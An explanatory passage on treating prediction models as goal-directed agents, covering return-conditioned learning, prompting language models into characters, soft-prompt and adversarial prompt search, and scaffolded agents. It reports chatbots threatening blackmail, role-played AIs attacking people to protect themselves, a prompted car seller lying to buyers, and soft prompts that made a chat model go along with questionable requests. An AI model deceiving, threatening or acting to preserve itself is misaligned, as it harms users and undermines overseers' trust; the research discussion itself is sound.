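Diffuser can also plan for a high return. A second network learns to predict the return of a path, and in each round Diffuser shifts the path slightly to raise this prediction. It then carries out the first action and plans again, like the model predictive controller in the heated room. On the walking and running tasks, this method scored 77.5, similar to the other methods. In a block-stacking test, one trained network averaged 54.4 out of 100 across three tasks, compared with 8.1 for versions of CQL trained for each type of task.

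Janner and colleagues also tried the more usual arrangement, in which the learned model only predicts consequences and a separate program searches for the best actions. With Diffuser as the predictor, this did no better than random. They note that powerful search programs tend to find plans that look excellent only because the learned model is wrong about them. When the model fills in the whole path, the plan has to resemble recorded behaviour as well as reach the goal. Planning this way is slow because every plan takes many rounds of denoising, but starting from the previous plan shortens the work considerably.

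### Treating success as an observation

The theory behind this steering is known as control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains it by adding an imaginary event to the model, "success", whose probability rises exponentially with the reward r:

p(success | a) = C exp(r/β)

The constant C keeps the probabilities from exceeding 1, and β is a positive number called the temperature. We pretend to have observed success and ask which action probably led to it. By Bayes' rule, C cancels and

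p(a | success) ∝ p(a) exp(r/β)

Suppose the recorded behaviour consists of a worse action (reward 0) 90% of the time and a better action (reward 2) 10% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.9 for the worse action and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for the better one, so the better action has a probability of 45%. At β = 0.25, the better action's weight is 0.1 × e⁸ ≈ 298 and its probability is 99.7%. If β is very large, its probability stays near 10%. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect as observing four independent successes instead of one, because exp(4r) is exp(r) multiplied by itself four times.

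The strength of the condition sets how hard the system optimises. With the same records and rewards, lowering the temperature β turns a slightly improved imitator into something close to a maximiser. As β approaches zero, how often an action appears in the records stops mattering, except that an action that never appears still has a probability of zero.

We can also describe the result as a compromise. Among all the ways of dividing probability between the actions, the formula picks the one with the highest value of

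expected reward − β × (divergence from the recorded behaviour)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. At β = 1, always taking the better action gives a reward of 2 but a divergence penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, for a net value of −0.3. Keeping to the recorded habits gives an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty. Taking the better action 45% of the time gives a net value of 0.49, the highest possible. Levine's main derivation assumes that every action is equally likely beforehand, which turns the divergence penalty into a bonus for acting randomly.

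For a sequence of actions, the rewards in the exponent add up. If each action has a deterministic effect, conditioning on success at every step makes the path with the highest total reward the most probable among paths that were equally likely beforehand.

### Results that came from luck

These methods treat a good result as evidence about the action. When chance also affects the result, a good result is also evidence of good luck.

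Suppose that a safe action always returns 1, and a lottery ticket returns 10 one time in 100 and otherwise nothing. The safe action never returns 10, so p(10 | safe) = 0, and a model conditioned on a return of 10 buys a ticket every time. Its average return is then 0.1, a tenth of what the safe action would give. The model chooses badly even though its predictions are correct. Everyone in the records who received 10 had bought a ticket, and more records of the same kind would show the same thing. The solver that relied on mild weather to warm the room made the same mistake.

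In this example, asking for 1 instead of 10 would produce the safe action, but the user would have to know that 1 was the best return to ask for. Sometimes no request works. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct a case in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1. With illustrative numbers, suppose a good action yields a return of 1 with probability 0.9, but people in the records choose it with probability 0.1. A bad action yields 1 with probability 0.1, and they choose it with probability 0.9. The weights for a return of 1 are 0.1 × 0.9 for the good action and 0.9 × 0.1 for the bad one. These are equal, so the model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 would give an even lower average.

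Softening the condition doesn't help with the lottery either. If both actions are equally likely beforehand and β = 1, the lottery's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 ≈ 221 and the safe action's is e ≈ 2.7. The lottery therefore gets about 99% of the probability, because its rare, large payoff dominates the average of the exponentials. Levine explains that conditioning on success amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to its actions.

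He corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the choice of action vary. The chance of winning then stays at 1% however much anyone wants to win, and each action's weight depends on its expected reward. The lottery's weight falls to e^0.1 ≈ 1.1, and its probability to 29%. At β = 0.25, its probability is about 3%, so optimising harder now improves the choice.

Applying this repair requires knowing which parts of a record the agent controlled. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that, given unlimited data, a conditioned model reliably achieves a goal if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the predicted behaviour of the environment unchanged. A return of 10 fails this condition because it raises the predicted chance of a winning ticket from 1% to 100%. The condition applies to goal states as well as returns, so fixing the end of a path,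 as Diffuser does, carries the same risk wherever chance affects whether the agent gets there.

Their fix, ESPER, replaces the return in each record with an average that doesn't depend on luck. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and a second predicts the environment's next state using the group labels. Training penalises the first network whenever its labels improve that prediction, so that it can't group the lucky runs together. The labels must still help to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the first network could put every run in one group. Each run then receives its group's average return, and the policy trains on these averages. In the lottery, the runs with tickets would all receive an average of 0.1 and the safe runs an average of 1, so asking for 1, now the highest return in the data, gives the safe action.

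Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a maximum possible score of 1. In a gambling game with one safe option, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while ESPER and CQL both scored 1. In a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, CQL 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Training on all 5 million frames instead of a twentieth of them did not improve the Decision Transformer's results on 2048. The third task was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects one column. ESPER scored 0.99, and it could also lose reliably when given a loss as its target. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's score in this game as 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

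ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment to tell luck from skill, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns as goals. They also argue that the usual benchmarks had hidden the problem, because Atari games and simulated robots involve little randomness, unlike conversation or driving in traffic.

### Results that the records don't contain

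Bayes' rule gives no answer when the requested return is higher than any in the records, because p(R | s) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network will still output an action, but which one depends on how the network generalises. Suppose that heater settings of 1, 2 and 3 brought returns of 1, 2 and 3 in the records, and somebody requests a return of 6. A network that learned to match the setting to the return outputs 6, while a network that learned to use setting 3 for any return of 3 or more outputs 3, even though both predict every record perfectly.

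The Decision Transformer's results were mixed in this way. Chen and colleagues found that on Seaquest, asking for a higher return than any in the data could produce one. They set the target at about five times the best return in the data for both Seaquest and Qbert, but on Qbert the model did slightly worse than plain imitation. For one of the robots, whose data were relatively poor, they got better results by asking for half of an expert's score. Porby's description of such models as able to play "a bit beyond" the levels they have seen seems about right, though the effect is unreliable.

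Rare results cause trouble even when they do occur in the records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the share of recorded runs that achieved the requested return. The proof assumes that each reward received is subtracted from the target, as in the Decision Transformer. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the runs achieved the requested return. If only one run in a thousand did, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero, and requesting the best achievable return gives the best policy as long as some runs achieved it.

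That last guarantee assumes unlimited data, and the amount needed in practice can be absurdly large. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a player chooses between two routes in a game without randomness. On the good route each correct move earns one point, but the recorded players made the correct move only one time in ten. On the poor route a correct move earns half a point, and they made it half the time. A wrong move ends the scoring on either route. The probability of three correct moves in a row on the good route is 0.001, while the probability of six in a row on the poor route, which earn the same three points, is about 0.016. A model asked for three points therefore usually takes the poor route. To make it prefer the good one, the user must ask for more points than the poor route can give, and in a game of 20 steps fewer than one recorded run in ten billion earned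 that many.

The problem is that p(R | s, a) depends on how well the recorded players followed up on an action, not on how well anyone could have. Conventional methods such as CQL instead use dynamic programming, which works backward from later steps and values each action by the best outcome that could follow it. These methods need each good move to appear somewhere in the data, but the moves don't have to appear together in one sequence.

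Dynamic programming can also join pieces of different runs, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recorded run goes from A to B and then into a dead end, and another goes from C through B to the goal. No recorded run leads from A to the goal, but the first run's path from A to B and the second's path from B to the goal together form a route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning can't stitch runs together in general, even with unlimited data.

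Stitching does happen in particular cases. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of points and had it generate short routes, 15.8% of which joined pieces of separate walks. In that experiment the model also predicted the return-to-go at each point, and software biased the prediction towards the highest values, in effect setting a new and more ambitious target at every step. Their other experiments did not use this bias. Diffuser stitches more readily, because each round of denoising only fits neighbouring steps to each other. After training on straight paths alone, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two paths where they crossed.

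*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the Decision Transformer its own chapter and calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach. The chapter also covers QDT and Elastic DT, two later designs meant to overcome it.

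## Prompting a language model into a character with goals

The Decision Transformer can take its target as a number because every recorded run in its training data is labeled with its return. A language model's training text has no such labels. A post on a chess forum, for example, isn't labeled with its author's skill or goal in writing it. But both affect what the author writes, so a model that infers them from the opening lines will predict the rest better. Prompting relies on this ability. The user supplies the opening lines, and the model continues them as their likely author would. If that author would be trying to win a game or sell a car, the model predicts what someone with that aim would write next.

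### Inferring an author from a text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) bases this argument on how people come to write things. An author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to a text. A language model is trained only on the texts, which come from millions of people who disagree with one another, so the model as a whole has no consistent beliefs or desires. But a single document usually has one author. Andreas imagines a text that starts to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the text well, a model has to predict what else someone who did would believe.

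Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles, without any information about who wrote them. He then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of each article, and it identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is about the best possible accuracy, assuming that each token is one statement and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. One in sixteen of the authors who believe everything will draw their first five statements from a single set by chance, which makes them indistinguishable at that point from authors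 who believe only that set.

Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. When he started it from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time. In this very small case, f is the network as a whole, which is not an A-type author because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Fixing its starting state gives f_c, which acts like an A-type author.

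The encyclopaedia's authors have beliefs but no aims, so Andreas turned to other researchers' experiments on real text for evidence about aims. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that a single unit inside it tracked whether the reviewer meant to praise or criticise. They could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

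Stephanie Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a second prompt, which attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who thinks carefully and wants to tell the truth, it answered 58% truthfully. A third prompt, full of conspiracy theories, brought the share below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the same network answered differently depending on who seemed to be answering.

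This fits Andreas's account, but a model could also get such results by copying how careful professors write, without representing anybody's desires. The answers are also single replies, whereas pursuing a goal usually takes many steps. Andreas claimed only that models represent narrow slices of belief and desire in some contexts. He doubted that a network of fixed depth could do the open-ended search that planning needs. As a partial remedy, he mentioned letting the model write out intermediate steps, which developers have since made standard practice.

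### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a prompt can establish a character. Suppose determined chess players write one in 1,000 of the texts a model might be continuing, and each line of the prompt is five times as likely to appear in a text by such a player as in a text by anyone else. The odds that the writer is a determined chess player start at 1 to 999, and each line multiplies them by five. After four lines they are 625 to 999, a probability of 38%. After six lines they are 15,625 to 999, or 94%.

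The model's next move averages over the possible authors:

p(move | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) p(move | author, prompt)

As before, suppose the determined player finds the winning move nine times in ten and every other player finds it twice in ten. The probability of the winning move is 0.20 with no prompt, 0.47 after four lines and 0.86 after six.

After four lines, the probability that the player is determined to win is 38%. This measures uncertainty about which player is writing, not how much the player wants to win. The software then draws one move and adds it to the text, where it becomes further evidence. The probability rises to 74% if that move is the winning one and falls to 7% if it is any other. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore settle into different players within a few moves, with only one playing to win. The same process can change a character halfway through a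 long text if an unlikely draw makes a different author more probable.

The calculation assumes that each line adds new evidence. Six copies of one line would be weaker evidence than six different lines, because anyone who wrote the line once might have pasted it again.

It also assumes that the prompt has no rival explanations. Suppose that another three texts in 1,000 come from storytellers who write about determined chess players and would be just as likely to write each of these lines. The player's probability then can't rise above 25%, however many such lines the prompt contains, because each line raises the storyteller's probability by the same factor. The difference matters because a storyteller might prefer an exciting game to a won one. To separate the two, the prompt needs something that only one of them would write, such as a bare list of moves in the format of a tournament database.

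### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to chatbots. To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers add software that alternates the user's text with the model's. They also add an opening text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then writes the assistant's replies because they are the most likely continuation.

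What the user types is also evidence about which character is speaking, and it can outweigh the opening text. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them with blackmail or declared its love for them. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model's training text contains many love triangles and many stories in which an AI system attacks people to protect itself. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these plots, the rejected lover or the rogue machine becomes a more probable speaker. On this view, the model can play unpleasant characters as well as pleasant ones and has no true voice behind them, so a user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered what it really wants.

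A language model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. (It could choose one by writing it down in notes hidden from the user.) Shanahan and colleagues call the set of characters still consistent with the text a superposition. A character's goals can also be unsettled. If a prompt establishes only that someone is ambitious, the person may seek money in one continuation and political office in another.

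Even survival is an ambiguous aim for a chatbot. A character trying to preserve itself might protect the servers it runs on, all the conversations running at that moment, only the current one, or a saved copy that somebody could restart later. Shanahan and colleagues expect the prompt, the conversation and the training text about AI systems to determine which of these the character tries to protect.

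A character can nevertheless behave in a way that depends on its effects. Shanahan and colleagues imagine prompting a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage. If the buyers swapped what they knew, the model would have to swap its lies too. A dealer that adjusted its lies this way would pass the counterfactual half of our working test for goal-directed behaviour.

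Like janus, Shanahan and colleagues attribute such aims to the character, not the simulator. porby applies the same distinction to instrumental behaviour in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. When the chess character gives up a pawn to open a line of attack, the sacrifice is instrumental for the character but not for the model.

This difference matters less to the people affected by what the model does. Shanahan and colleagues write that once role-played actions reach the world, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". A user who is tricked into sending real money to a real bank account loses it even if the swindler was only a character. Researchers have since tested newer models by giving them goals in a prompt and tools to act with.

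Role play may also describe a chatbot less well after further training. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models trained only on prediction, and warned that reinforcement learning might start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) gives this warning some support. Models trained with human feedback predicted text worse than the models they came from, and did not match them even when retrained on prediction, so the feedback had probably done more than add a fixed prompt. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) nevertheless keeps the role-play view. It argues that these systems, unlike people, have no stable self beneath the roles they take on, and that a user changes the mixture of characters that made up the system's identity by going back to an earlier point in a conversation and taking another branch.

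### Rare characters and specific prompts

Porby's imaginary switch had 10^500 positions, with DevilBot at only one of them. If each line of a prompt favours DevilBot by five to one, as the chess lines did for the determined player, reaching even odds takes 500/log₁₀5, or 716, lines, about the length of a long short story. More specific lines can make the prompt much shorter. If each line is ten billion times as likely to come from DevilBot as from anything else, 50 lines are enough.

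If each position of the switch is a particular text, the text can be short. A vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows more than 10^500 different texts of 104 tokens, which is roughly a paragraph. If only one of them were dangerous, random typing almost certainly wouldn't produce it, but anyone with a copy could paste it in.

As porby concedes, a character that is rare in random samples may still be easy to produce on purpose. According to the *FAQ*, a strong predictor would bring about doom if it were conditioned to predict only sequences that lead to doom. Porby still claims that someone would have to work to get this result from a predictor, whereas a powerful optimiser with a badly specified goal tends towards it by default. How reassuring this difference is depends on how much work the predictor would require.

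### Measuring how much prompting a behaviour takes

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Porby (2024) proposed measuring this work in tokens, partly out of worry that people might accidentally nudge a strong model into acting as a deceptive optimiser. Porby later published the experiments under the name Ross Nordby, in a paper with the same title (Nordby, 2025).

A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. An ordinary prompt can use only the lists for tokens in the model's vocabulary, but in a soft prompt an optimiser chooses the numbers freely. It runs the model, measures how far the output is from the target behaviour and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times without changing the model's weights.

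Nordby defines the conditional distance from a model to a behaviour as the smallest number of soft tokens, n, that brings the loss L(n) down to a chosen threshold T:

C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A loss of 0 means perfect prediction, and a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%. For tasks with no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for saturation, the point after which another token makes no meaningful difference.

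The main tests used Pythia, a family of small language models. For the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the losses were:

| Soft tokens | Repeat one token | Repeat nine tokens | Find a path across a grid | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 1.11 |

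Four soft tokens were enough to make the model repeat a single token almost perfectly, while its chess predictions kept improving up to about 512 soft tokens. Larger models generally needed less prompting. With one soft token, the loss for repeating a single token fell from 1.81 in the smallest model to 0.158 in one with 410 million parameters.

The chess result doesn't measure the distance from these models to a determined chess player. Even with the best soft prompts, the models struggled to produce valid moves, and Nordby suspects the prompts mainly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. These models probably contained no competent player for a prompt to bring out.

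Nordby also used soft prompts to look for signs of an unwanted goal. If a model were pursuing a goal other than prediction, that goal would bias its predictions on its training data, and a soft prompt might correct the bias. Soft prompts of up to 64 tokens did not improve these predictions in the Pythia models, as expected if the models only predict.

Soft prompts had more effect on the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Chat training had made it slightly worse than the original model at predicting ordinary text, and giving both versions soft prompts of 64 tokens closed about two thirds of the gap. The prompted chat model still tended to write dialogue, but the assistant in that dialogue was far more willing to go along with questionable requests.

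These distances are rough. Nordby didn't have the computing power to finish training most of the soft prompts, so fewer tokens might be enough, and failing to find a soft prompt doesn't prove that none exists. Even when a soft prompt works, a user might not be able to get the same effect by typing, because the vocabulary may contain nothing similar. The number of tokens needed also depends on what shorthand the model has learned. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby suggests training a model to respond to a single new token as it would to a 30,000-token prompt, which would put even complicated behaviour one token away.

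*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts made of ordinary tokens using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. It treats the existing text as the state of the system, like the temperature of a room, and the prompt as the control input, like the heating. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it, not counting prompts that already contain the output. Given a set of texts, each with a desired output, a model is k-ε controllable if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the texts, some prompt of at most k tokens makes it produce the desired output.

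The experiments covered three models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. A search program looked for up to ten tokens to place before a short Wikipedia passage so that a chosen token became the model's most likely next one. It succeeded over 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. On Falcon-7b, it succeeded 46% of the time with tokens picked at random from the whole ranking. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

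In the chess calculation, a rarer character needs more lines of evidence, but Bhargava and colleagues found almost no such pattern. Among the randomly picked tokens they could reach, unlikely ones took about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. Their search kept any prompt that worked, readable or not, and these prompts probably exploited quirks of the network instead of giving evidence about an author. The Bayesian picture therefore seems to fit prompts that resemble the start of a real document better than it fits these. That also makes rarity an even weaker guarantee against someone searching for a dangerous prompt.

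The percentages are lower limits, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far a prompt can change the output of self-attention, the part of the network that passes information between tokens. If the existing text pushes a self-attention layer's output far enough from the desired one, no prompt of k tokens can bring it back. The push that a prompt might be able to overcome grows in proportion to k, so the proof rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. The proof covers only a single layer, and the experiments covered only a single output token. Neither Nordby nor Bhargava and colleagues measured whether a prompt can get a model to work towards a goal for a thousand words, which is much harder than getting it to produce one chosen word.

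### Asking for more than a person could write

Some prompts describe a text that hardly anyone could have written. Suppose a user wants a proof of a famous open problem and types the title of a paper that claims to contain one. Most papers with such titles contain mistaken proofs by amateurs, so a good predictor continues with a mistaken proof. As in our lottery, the condition selects whatever usually goes with it, which may not be what the user wanted.

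The user can rule out the amateurs by adding evidence that the proof is correct, such as reports from expert referees. But this makes it even less likely that any human wrote the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that when a request goes beyond what people would normally produce, other explanations for the text, such as an AI system having written it, can become more likely than a human author.

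As an invented example, suppose AI systems write one in 1,000 texts on a subject. A human author would produce a result of the required quality once in ten million attempts, and an AI author once in 100. Multiplying each group's share of texts by its success rate gives 0.001 × 0.01 for AI authors and 0.999 × 0.0000001 for human ones, so the probability that an AI wrote the result is 99%. For an ordinary result, which both would produce once in 100 attempts, that probability stays at 0.1%.

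The user asked only for a proof, but the model now has to predict what an advanced AI system would write, and such a system might have aims of its own. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in ten to the author being an AI that would use a good proof to further some harmful plan. If such AIs write proofs as good as the others do, a good proof doesn't change that probability. A line in the prompt saying the author is honest may not help much either, since a dishonest author would say the same.

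*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that this can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, because a weaker model can still try to predict what a malign superintelligence would do. Its own abilities would limit the imitation, so the danger is greater with stronger predictors. The paper also discusses a model that seemed to treat an article as written by an AI. The model may have recognised its own output as machine-written, or it may have reacted to the phrase "This article was written by" appearing late in the text, where a human author would be unlikely to put it.

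An accurate predictor's guesses about the aims of AI authors will reflect how AI systems are likely to turn out. Asking the predictor for those authors' work is therefore safe only if the AI systems would have been safe anyway. The paper concludes that unless someone solves this problem, conditioning predictors does nothing to reduce the overall risk of an AI catastrophe.

One way to limit the problem is to ask only for text that a skilled person might plausibly have written, though this gives up some of what a strong predictor could do. With the numbers above, a human and an AI are equally likely to be the author when a human would produce the requested result about once in 100,000 attempts. If AI systems wrote one text in ten instead of one in 1,000, the two would be equally likely when a human would succeed about once in 900 attempts. The range of safe requests therefore shrinks as AI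 systems write more of the text that models learn from.

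## When a predictor's outputs become actions

A chess move or a lie that a language model writes has no effect outside the text until something acts on it. In most systems built on language models, that something is a scaffold, ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly, stores its outputs and connects it to tools such as a command line. This creates two problems for a predictor. The text it reads now includes its own choices, and the events it predicts may depend on its predictions.

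### One cycle of a scaffold

Suppose a user asks such a system to repair the contact form on a website. The software assembles a text containing the request, a list of commands the system may use, and a record of what has happened so far, which is empty at first. It then runs the model, which predicts how a competent engineer would continue. The most likely continuation is a command to read the error log. The software executes that command on the web server, adds the command and the log to the record, and runs the model on the longer text. If the log shows that the form is using an old mail password, the most likely next command updates it. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the software reaches its step limit.

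At each step the model only continues a text, as it would continue a recipe. But its next input now depends on what its last output did to the server, so the model and the server form a feedback loop, as the controller and the heated room do.

The record holds the goal between steps. The model's weights don't change while the system runs, and only the text carries information from one run to the next. (The software may save some of the model's intermediate calculations, but it could recompute them from the text.) If somebody changed "repair" to "remove" in the stored request, the same model would start dismantling the form at the next step. If somebody instead replaced the model with another competent one and kept the record, the repair would probably continue.

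The system can also keep pursuing the goal after the request is gone. If the record grows too long and the software drops the oldest lines, a long list of repair commands is still good evidence of what their author was trying to do. But the system is then working from an inferred goal, which can drift. If the last twenty commands all concerned the mail server, the most likely continuation might be more work on the mail server rather than the contact form.

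The model's skill and its tendency to act on a request come from its weights. A model trained only on recipes could not repair anything, even given the same record.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

The log in this record came from the server and the commands from the model, but a model trained only to predict text uses both as evidence in the same way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this leads to an error they call delusion.

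Their simplest example has a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. In a slightly noisier version, a prize is behind one of two doors, and a model learns from records of experts who had inside information and picked the correct door 90% of the time. The records show which door each expert picked and what was behind it, but not the inside information. Anyone who sees an expert pick the left door should conclude that the prize is probably there:

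P(prize left | expert picks left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model has to pick a door itself. It has no inside information, so it gives each door a probability of 50%, and the software draws "left" at random. The software adds this choice to the record and runs the model again. The record is now identical to one in which an expert picked the left door, so the model gives a 90% probability that the prize is behind that door. The correct probability is still 50%, because a random draw reveals nothing about where the prize is.

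The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, which researchers write with the word "do":

P(prize left | do(pick left)) = P(prize left) = 0.5

An expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location influenced it, but the location doesn't influence a random draw. A system can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the hypothesis that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which keeps the body's own movements from registering as outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

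An intervention can change the probability. If a game host waited for each choice and then put the prize behind the chosen door 90% of the time, picking the left door would make it 90% likely that the prize was there. The records of choices and prizes could be identical in both games, so they aren't enough to determine which calculation a model should use. That also depends on whether the host placed the prize before or after the choice.

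The error does little harm if the model opens the door immediately and sees what is there, but it does more harm when evidence arrives gradually. Suppose the model first gets a clue that is correct 70% of the time, and the clue points to the door on the right. The odds that the prize is on the left should fall to 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. But a model that has treated its own choice of the left door as an expert's starts from odds of 9 to 1, and the clue reduces them only to 27 to 7, a probability of 79%.

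A model that makes repeated choices can even become more confident in a choice after it fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator didn't know which machine was best, but it counted each of its own picks as six-to-one evidence for that machine over any other, because an expert would pick the best machine six times as often. A loss was only three-to-one evidence against the machine, so picking a machine and losing doubled the odds that it was the best. After one losing play, the machine's probability of being the best rose from 20% to 33%, when the loss alone should have lowered it to about 8%.

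In one of three twenty-round runs, this imitator played the same wrong machine nineteen times and won five times. In another it settled on a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the simulation treated past choices as interventions, the imitator tried several machines in each of three runs and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

Language models are prone to the same error when they guess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't tell who wrote a research paper and writes "Maxwell" at random. People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author and repeats the claim with more confidence. A scaffolded model could do the same with a diagnosis. If it writes, before reading the log, that the mail password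 has expired, it may choose later commands as if that guess were a finding.

How much this matters depends on what else the model can observe. A clear error log makes a mistaken guess unlikely, so Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains. They think it can be large when the evidence is ambiguous and the model can't collect more. Neither they nor Douglas and colleagues measured how much of the false information large language models produce comes from delusion.

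Adding more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the model's predictions about experts are already correct. Ortega and colleagues instead propose counterfactual teaching. The model makes its own choice, which stays in the record. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training rewards the model for predicting that choice. The model learns to predict experts from a history that contains its own uninformed choices. But this requires an expert available throughout training. If the model picks left where a recorded expert picked right, the recording can't show what that expert would have done after going left. Another recording that starts with "left" may come from a game where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues consider learning to act from recordings alone an open problem.

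### Expecting a worse player to finish the job

A model's predictions of its own later actions can also differ from the actions it actually takes. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

In one example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses later, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds. If the model learns from players who choose at random, one game in eight that it sees is a win with three diamonds. Half of the games start with a heart and half of those win, so one game in four is a win that starts with a heart. Among the winning games, twice as many start with a heart as with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two times in three.

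The model correctly predicts that most recorded players who started with a diamond lost. But if the model starts with a diamond, it will play two more diamonds and win every time, because no other continuation wins. Its first move depends on how well the recorded players finished the game, even though it would finish better than they did. In the earlier example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the same problem led a model asked for three points to take the worse of two routes.

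Douglas and colleagues show that repeatedly training the model on its own successful games fixes this. In the card game, the conditioned model wins two thirds of its games. It gets half of those wins with three diamonds and half after starting with a heart, so if it trains on them, it starts with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, first to 2 to 1 and then to 4 to 1. After ten rounds in total, the probability of starting with a diamond is 99.8%. They prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any game with a finite number of states, actions and steps and a single win-or-lose result at the end, as long as the original model gives every action some probability.

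The same procedure would fix the problem in our earlier example, where conditioning on success left a good action and a bad one equally likely. The good action succeeded nine times as often, so training the model on its own successes would multiply that action's odds by nine, raising its probability from 50% to 90%. A second round would raise it to almost 99%.

Training the model on its own games also reduces delusion, provided that the data include the games it lost. If the model picks doors at random and records every result, the prize is behind the left door in half of the games in which it picked left. Treating the choice as ordinary evidence then gives a 50% chance that the prize is behind the chosen door, the same as treating the choice as an intervention.

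Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten always had the same correct positions, and the other five varied from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the full code, but the model could learn only the ten fixed positions. After it had set the other five, it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. Training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, cut the error in this prediction from 1.39 to 0.18 on a measure of divergence, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

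In a second experiment, they trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it on 10,000 of the games it had played, all ones in which it had moved first. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

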